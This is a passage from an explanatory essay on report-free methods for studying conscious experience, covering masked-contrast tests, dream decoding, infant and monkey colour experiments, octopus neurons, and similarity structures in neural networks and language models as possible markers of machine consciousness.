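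A more basic difficulty is that the task requires a deliberate choice. If people have an experience without cognitive access to it, they can't use it to decide which patch has the higher contrast. Someone who believes in such experiences, as Block does, could therefore expect people to choose at random. Carruthers and colleagues say only that if qualities are independent of cognitive function, the pattern found with visible stimuli "can be found" with invisible ones. Failing to find it wouldn't refute the view that qualities are independent of cognitive function.

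Norman, Heywood and Kentridge avoided this difficulty by measuring how unseen shapes affected the speed of responses to something visible. Researchers could do the same with masked patches. But a change in speed would be even further from a measure of appearance, because people wouldn't be comparing the patches.

### Related experiments and useful controls

Carruthers and colleagues proposed the masked test but gave no results. Some existing experiments are similar and suggest what could go wrong. Schneider's 2006 experiment included discs near or below the detection threshold, and cues did change their apparent contrast. But the change depended on whether the cue was light or dark, which suggests that the cue and the disc interacted directly. Prinzmetal and colleagues found that people could favour a cued location even when it was blank.

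*Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting* describes another useful design. A dot appeared on one side for 50 milliseconds as a cue, and a tilted patch followed for 16 milliseconds, except on some trials when no patch appeared. Participants then made a forced choice. The masked test would also need trials without a patch. The design would need changes because it showed only one patch at a time, leaving nothing to match it to, and because the patch appeared 300 milliseconds after the cue, when transient attention should have faded.

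Several controls could test the ordinary explanations of a positive result.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the cued side | Show a masked blank on each side | They still choose the cued side more often |
| Any cue biases the choice, whatever its timing | Show the cue after the patches | The effect remains |
| The cue's light changes the patch | Use both light and dark cues | The shift depends on the cue's brightness |
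| The cue makes the patch detectable | Ask people to choose between a patch and a blank, with the same cues | They do better than chance |
| People are faintly aware but cautious | Reward them for reporting faint glimpses | They report more glimpses with patches than with blanks |

The equality question would be of little use here, because two patches that people can't see would presumably always seem equal.

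None of these controls can distinguish an unconscious signal strengthened by attention from an appearance that nobody can report, since both would produce the same choices. Researchers could get some indirect evidence by varying the delay between the patches and the mask. If the shift in contrast disappeared at the delay where people stopped reporting the patches, it would seem to depend on awareness. If it continued at shorter delays, as the influence of masked words does, it would look more like ordinary unconscious processing. A defender of unreported appearances could still say that the masked words had an appearance too.

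## Using the methods on dreamers, infants, animals and artificial networks

The masked test and most similarity judgements require a subject who is awake and can follow instructions. Many of the subjects for whom researchers most want a report-free measure don't meet these requirements. To use the neural map on them, researchers would need similarity judgements, recordings of neural activity and some reason to think that the subject has experiences. Adults who dream clearly have experiences when they are awake, but they can't compare colours on request while asleep. Researchers can record all of an artificial network's activity, but the recordings don't show whether it has experiences.

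### Dreamers

Researchers usually study dreams by waking people and asking what they dreamed. In sleep laboratories, people woken from rapid eye movement (REM) sleep report a dream about 80–90% of the time. Yet after a full night with several periods of REM sleep, they rarely report more than one. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (2021) attributes this to people forming new memories poorly while asleep and holding little in mind after the dream ends. Dreamers may also fill the gaps with details they never dreamed, and nobody can check the report against the dream.

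Carruthers and colleagues note that dreams collected at home tend to be more bizarre than those collected in a laboratory, where the surroundings may affect what people dream. Collecting reports at home avoids this possible influence, but people there usually report in the morning, long after the dream.

Eye movements can't reliably replace a dreamer's memory as evidence of what happened in a dream. In the 1950s, William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman recorded vertical eye movements from a sleeper who later described throwing basketballs at a net. But some eye movements in sleep match nothing in the reported dream, and some occur at speeds that waking people don't use to look around. An experimenter also can't tell whether the throw in the dream happened at the same moment as the movement.

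Carruthers and colleagues suggest teaching lucid dreamers, who can already signal with their eyes, a simple code a little like Morse so they can describe more of what they experience. Hand signals didn't work because the twitches were too faint and unreliable. With a good enough code, a lucid dreamer could perhaps compare three dreamed colours and signal the odd one out, which would provide similarity judgements made during a dream. However, lucid dreamers have more control over what they do than other dreamers, so their dreams may not be typical.

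Experimenters can't use the match-to-target test on dreamers because they can't put a patch of 22% contrast into a dream. Pressing on the sleeper's arm is the most reliable way to influence a dream from outside, but the dreamer may experience the pressure as pain or swelling.

### Reading a waking map during sleep

An activation space from waking life might still help, if the sleeping brain uses the same patterns. The best evidence comes from a 2013 experiment by Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues, whose data Horikawa and Kamitani (2017), in *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding*, analysed again. Volunteers fell asleep in a brain scanner. When electrodes on the scalp picked up a pattern typical of the start of sleep, the experimenters woke them and asked what they had been seeing. They repeated this until each volunteer had given at least 200 reports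 of something visual. (Carruthers and colleagues mention only "50 or so" awakenings.)

The researchers sorted the things volunteers reported into categories, 26 for one volunteer and 16 for another. They then trained a computer program on brain activity recorded while the volunteers were awake and looking at pictures from those categories. The program could use activity from just before an awakening to predict which things the volunteer would report. Its predictions were more accurate with activity from later visual areas than from early ones. The researchers used the reports to choose the categories and check the predictions, but the training data came from waking vision.

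Horikawa and Kamitani's 2017 analysis did not require them to specify the dream categories in advance. They used data from two men who had looked at 1,200 pictures of 150 kinds of object while awake. An artificial network trained to recognise objects turned each picture into a list of visual features, and a program learned to predict these features from the men's brain activity. The researchers then applied the program to brain activity from the last nine seconds before each awakening. They compared the predicted features with the average features of a category the man had reported and one he hadn't. The predictions were closer to the reported category more often than expected by chance, although accuracy was low.

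This is some evidence that the waking map still works in sleep, and because the program predicted features as well as names, part of the map's structure may also hold in sleep. But the evidence comes from two people, and the recordings are from the start of sleep. *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness* cautions that the brain activity behind this imagery may differ from that behind REM dreams. Horikawa and Kamitani leave open whether the dreaming brain represents colour and contrast, the qualities the two proposals would measure.

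Even if it does, sleep could change the patterns enough to mislead a researcher. If sleep halved all activity in the earlier three-unit example, a dream of red would produce the same pattern as a dim red light. This pattern's Euclidean distance is 0.46 from waking red and 0.44 from waking orange, so a researcher using that measure would conclude that the person dreamed of orange. Correlation distance would avoid the mistake.

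The researcher would also have to know whether the person was dreaming. The review of dream studies describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep. Before awakenings that produced a dream report, slow brain rhythms at the back of the head were weaker and fast ones stronger, even when people knew they had been dreaming but couldn't remember what about. Researchers could use this sign to decide whether somebody is dreaming, and the activation space to work out what the dream is like. Both would depend on reports given after waking, so a person who dreamed and forgot everything would count as not having dreamed.

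Lucid dreamers could provide a better check. If they signalled with their eyes whenever they saw something red, researchers could test whether the waking pattern for red appeared at that moment. To extend the result to ordinary dreams, researchers would then need to assume only that the brain codes colour the same way in both kinds of dream.

### Infants

With infants, unlike with dreamers, experimenters can control exactly what the subject sees. Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, showed babies aged four to six months the same hue over eight trials and then introduced a new one. Babies tend to look longer at something new, so a longer look suggests that they treat the second hue as different. The experiment tested 13 pairs drawn from 14 hues, with a separate group of babies for each pair. The researchers inferred from the results that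 babies have categories for red, yellow, green, blue and purple, which correspond closely to distinctions that many languages make.

This falls far short of a quality space, because fourteen hues make 91 pairs and each baby contributed to only one. The method also shows whether babies respond to a change, not how big the change seems to them. A map built from the five categories alone would put red as far from yellow as from green. According to a caption from the study, quoted on the website Origins of Mind, distances in the standard CIELAB colour space didn't predict which new hues the babies preferred. Either colours look different to babies than to adults, or looking times don't measure similarity the way adults' judgements do.

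Babies also prefer some colours to others. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like* reanalysed first looks from the same experiment, made before the babies had time to get bored. If babies prefer blue to a yellowish green, they may look longer when blue replaces the green simply because they like it. Researchers can control for this by reversing the order for half the babies. Suppose babies look at blue for one second longer than green because they prefer it, and novelty has no effect. Babies shown green then blue will look one second longer after the change, those shown blue then green will look one second less, and the average change will be zero.

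A brain measure would avoid some of these problems. Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, measured blood oxygen in babies aged five to seven months by shining near-infrared light through their scalps. The babies watched a colour change once a second, either between green and blue or between two greens that were equally far apart in a standard colour space. Only the change between green and blue increased the response over the areas where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. Testing every pair of colours this way would produce a dissimilarity matrix from the infant brain, but it would take far longer than most babies will sit still.

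Researchers would still have to assume that these responses reflect how colours look to babies. Maule and Franklin (2019), in *Color categorization in infants*, suggest that infant categories may come from low-level mechanisms that compare signals from different types of cone cell. In adults, V1 seems to retain the structure of such signals, and its arrangement of hues doesn't match the one in experience. If the same signals determine where a baby looks, looking times might reveal which colours the early visual system can distinguish, but very little about experience. Kuriki and colleagues' result suggests that later areas are also involved. But a change from green to blue may hold a baby's attention better, which could increase the response without any difference in how colours are arranged.

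Children can judge colours on a touch screen from about the age of three, so researchers could test the same children as babies and again at three to see whether how they looked at colours as babies predicts their later judgements. The match-to-target test is harder to adapt for babies. They might look first at the patch with more contrast, which could replace a spoken choice, but the cue would also attract their eyes. A shift towards the cued patch would therefore not be evidence of a change in its apparent contrast.

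### Monkeys

Monkeys can do many more trials than babies and can learn a matching task without words. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained four macaques to look at a coloured disc, wait less than a second after it disappeared, and pick the same colour from four options by moving their eyes. The monkeys received a reward only for an exact match. They completed 209,456 trials with 64 evenly spaced hues.

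The mistakes are useful because if a monkey often picks turquoise after seeing teal, the two colours are probably similar to it. In a sample with equal data from each animal, the monkeys were wrong on about 40% of trials, which gave the researchers enough mistakes to estimate how similar each hue was to every other. The monkeys confused neighbouring hues more than distant ones, so the colours had an order for them, as they do for people.

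The monkeys' mistakes leaned towards peach and teal. Garside and colleagues considered whether the monkeys shared categories for these two colours, or whether hues near them look more alike than the standard colour space implies. A category for teal should pull choices towards its centre, so monkeys should mistake a bluish green for teal more often than the reverse. If the hues merely look more alike, the two mistakes should be equally common. The combined data fitted the similarity explanation better, although one monkey's mistakes were lopsided around pea green, which suggests that it had a category the others lacked. When the researchers reanalysed data from people, they found effects of both categories and similarity.

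Garside and colleagues conclude that shared colour categories probably need language or some other form of human thought, whereas the ordering of colours doesn't. This is hard to reconcile with the five categories found in babies, though the team points out that babies of several months have already had considerable exposure to human culture. The tasks also differ, since the infant task measures interest in a change and the matching task measures memory for a colour. If a category can appear in one task and not the other, neither task's results can simply reflect how colours look.

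The monkeys' similarity matrix is also limited because mistakes only measure small differences well. In a choice between two colours, a monkey with a d′ of 1 will pick the wrong one 24% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a d′ of 4 and practically zero for a d′ of 8. But the monkeys also got between 6% and 14% of the easiest trials wrong, presumably through inattention, and these errors would hide the difference between 0.2% and zero. So the data can show that teal is closer to turquoise than to red, but not whether red looks twice as different from teal as purple does. An odd-one-out task, with a reward that doesn't depend on the answer, would be better for measuring large differences, though the monkey might then have no reason to try.

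A monkey might also match colours without experiencing them, as the blindsight patient GY may have told directions of motion apart without seeing them. Most researchers would assume that a healthy monkey looking at a bright disc is conscious of it. That assumption is reasonable because the monkey's visual system is similar to ours, but the experiment doesn't test it.

If we accept it, monkeys are the best animals for a test of matching spaces. Bohon and colleagues had no similarity judgements from their monkeys, but researchers could train monkeys on the matching task and record from V4 in the same animals. Monkeys could also learn to choose the patch with the higher contrast. For the masked version of the match-to-target test, they would need to learn a second response that means "I saw nothing", and researchers would again disagree about what such responses show.

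### Which neurons count in an octopus

An octopus has about 500 million neurons. According to *How to operationalise consciousness*, about 45 million are in the central brain, 120–180 million in the optic lobes behind the eyes, and about 350 million in the arms. The arms process much of what they touch and taste, and control much of their own movement, with little involvement from the brain. If octopuses are conscious, the basis of their consciousness may be spread across all these parts.

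A researcher building an activation space therefore has to decide which neurons to include. If the optic lobes contain 150 million neurons, a random sample of 1,000 neurons would include about 640 from the arms and only about 80 from the central brain. Suppose two shapes produce patterns that differ by 1 in each of 25 central neurons. The distance between them is √25 = 5. If the octopus also moves an arm, and 400 arm neurons change by 1, the distance becomes √425 = 20.6, but the movement alone would give a distance of 20. The map would mostly reflect arm movement. Leaving out the arms would solve this, but would assume that nothing in them contributes to what the octopus experiences.

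One could map the activation space of each part of an octopus's nervous system separately and see which map matches the animal's quality space. But building the quality space requires similarity judgements, and it is unclear whether these would belong to the whole octopus or to one of its arms. If an arm sorts rough objects from smooth ones using its own neurons, its choices will match the arm's activation space. That match would show which neurons controlled the choice, but not whether the arm, the whole octopus or neither felt the roughness.

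Camouflage is a more natural behaviour to measure. An octopus changes the colour and texture of its skin to match its surroundings, so a researcher could photograph the skin against many backgrounds and treat similar skin patterns as a sign that two backgrounds are alike for the animal. This would produce a detailed map without any training. But camouflage depends largely on light-sensitive cells in the skin, so the map might not reflect brain activity at all.

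Some octopuses imitate lionfish or flounders by rearranging their arms and changing how they swim. Carruthers and colleagues think this suggests that the octopuses are aware of how their bodies look from outside, but add that the animals may represent their shape and colour without being conscious of either. A similarity map wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict the same imitation. The example also weakens inferences about familiar animals, since if an octopus doesn't need consciousness for a behaviour, researchers need a reason to think a dog does.

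### Networks that share structure with people

In an artificial network, researchers can read the activation of every unit without noise, repeat an input as often as they like, and change any unit and observe the effect. They can therefore carry out every neural step of the method. They can also get similarity judgements from many networks. But they have no case in which they already know that a network has an experience, and the method started from such cases in people.

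In *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* (2019), Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues compared a network directly with the human brain, using recordings from electrodes that doctors had placed in patients' brains for medical reasons. Of 8,916 recording sites in 61 patients, 96 sites in 33 patients responded more to faces than to places or patterns. The researchers used RSA to compare these sites' responses to different faces with those in each layer of VGG-Face, a network that recognises faces about as well as people do.

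The two sets of distances correlated in the network's intermediate layers, but not in the early layers, which respond to simple features, or in the final ones, which identify the person. In two of the three sets of pictures, the correlation remained significant after correction for the number of layers tested. It didn't in the third, which had the fewest recording sites. When the researchers gave the network random weights, the match almost disappeared. A similar network trained to recognise objects matched the brain in much the same way as VGG-Face, so the structure doesn't depend on learning to identify faces.

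The team, which included the neuroscientist Rafael Malach, compares this to the evolution of wings. Insects, birds and bats evolved wings separately, and engineers put them on aeroplanes, which is good evidence that wings matter for flying. Similarly, if a brain and a network arrange faces in the same way, the arrangement probably matters for perceiving faces. The argument is stronger the more the two systems differ in other respects. The match also seems to depend on how a face looks rather than whose it is. Showing the network the same people with their faces turned to the side reduced the match, but removing the colour or the background didn't.

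In a later paper, *Local neuronal relational structures underlying the contents of human conscious experience*, Malach (2021) gives such structures a role in experience itself. Malach considers the view that separate cortical regions each produce their own category of experience, without needing activity across the whole brain. On this view, the arrangement of faces in a face area would be part of what it is like to see them.

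A sceptic can accept the argument about wings and draw the opposite conclusion about consciousness. VGG-Face has the arrangement, and hardly anyone thinks that it experiences faces. If it doesn't, the arrangement isn't enough for experience. A localist could reply that the structure determines what an experience is like, while something else determines whether there is one. That is coherent, but it means that the structure can't be used to detect experience. The patients also never judged how similar the faces looked, so the study matched two activation spaces without testing either against a quality space. The match is less surprising because, as Kob notes, networks trained on the same stimuli often develop similar structures.

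The problem is sharper for language models. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* compared the colour ratings of people with typical vision with those of colour-blind people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and with two standard colour spaces. Chance performance in the label-free test was about 1%.

| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation | Colours matched without labels |
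|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 matched typical people much more closely than colour-blind people did. But colour-blind people certainly experience colours, and nobody has established that GPT-4 experiences anything. A researcher who used the match as a test of colour experience would wrongly rank GPT-4 above colour-blind people.

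The argument about wings doesn't help here either, because GPT-4's colour structure didn't arise independently. The model learned mainly from text written by people who can see colours. *Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) compares such models to people blind from birth, who may know that red is more like pink than like blue. This is knowledge about how other people see, and it doesn't show how the system represents colours of its own.

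The ratings are also behaviour, and the researchers say it is unclear whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared activations in each layer of other language models with CIELAB. The resemblance was strongest in the middle layers and weakened in deeper ones, probably because those layers prepare the next word, which does not require keeping similar colours together. It was also stronger for descriptions that contained a basic colour word such as "red". So some language models have an activation space that partly resembles colour space, but the resemblance seems to depend on words.

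Models that process images don't necessarily do better. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested how 162 models trained on pictures and text linked 100 words to colours. Many were further from the human consensus than people usually are from one another, and the results depended heavily on which collection of pictures a model was trained on. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) adds that a network's colours can be compared with a geometric colour space, people's similarity judgements or their colour categories. These capture different aspects of colour perception, so a network that matches one well may not match the others.

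### Structure as a marker of machine consciousness

Some researchers look for markers, which are signs that suggest consciousness without proving it. The Transmitter's *Babies bees and bots on the hunt for markers of consciousness* compares these markers to a detective's clues. The approach appeals to people who doubt that a theory based on adult humans will apply to babies, bees or computers.

Behavioural markers are particularly weak for AI because of what researchers call the gaming problem: developers train these systems on human data to reproduce human traits (The Ethics Blog, 2025). An animal's cry of pain is some evidence of pain, but a chatbot can say it is in pain because people in its training data did. The blog concludes that such markers can't count as evidence of experience in AI. This may be too strong, since a behaviour could have more than one cause, but it is hard to say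 how much evidence the markers still provide.

*Representational markers of consciousness* proposes examining the internal representations that produce the behaviour. Neuroscientists would first identify the representations and processes behind a marker in humans. Researchers would then use interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network's activations represent, to search for them in an AI system. The proposal's main argument is that internal operations are much harder to copy than behaviour.

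This seems right for a long chain of operations, but not for similarity structure alone. A program can reproduce the four-colour square by storing eight numbers, two coordinates for each colour. A developer could also reward a network during training whenever its distances moved closer to a table of human judgements. Language models acquire much of the structure without anyone intending it, by learning to predict text. A colour map would be a more convincing marker if changing it also changed the system's judgements, which is the test suggested for V4.

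Demin and colleagues treat similarity structure as one of several conditions for "functional sentience", which they define as the processing of sensory signals that are both assertoric and qualitative. An assertoric signal presents its content as a fact about the world and persists even when the system has information that contradicts it, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does for people who have measured the lines. A qualitative signal has a place in a similarity structure, is immediately available for the system to reflect and act on, and concerns the system's own state. The last requirement excludes a model that only has information about how colours look to others.

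Researchers could test that requirement by merging the red and green signals from a robot's camera. If the robot judges colours from its own signals, its reds and greens should move closer together on the map, as they do for colour-blind people. If it relies on what it has read, it will keep rating red and green as very different whenever it can work out which is which. Passing would show that the similarities come from the robot's own sensors. A simple colour meter would also pass, so Demin and colleagues need their other conditions and claim only a functional kind of sentience.

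How much these results should change someone's mind depends on what they think consciousness requires. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish five levels where that requirement might lie: behaviour, computation, the system's internal causal structure, the organisation of a living body, and the relation between a body and its surroundings. They combine the evidence at each level with a person's confidence that the level is the critical one. For current language models, their illustrative probabilities of consciousness range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They stress that these figures show how much the answer depends on the assumptions and aren't estimates of the real probability.

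In their model, evidence about a system's finer organisation counts for more than evidence about its surface behaviour, so a colour map found in a network's activations is better evidence than the same map built from its answers. But such a map describes what the network computes. Someone who thinks consciousness needs a living body could find a perfect colour solid inside a language model and have almost no reason to change their estimate of how likely the model is to be conscious.
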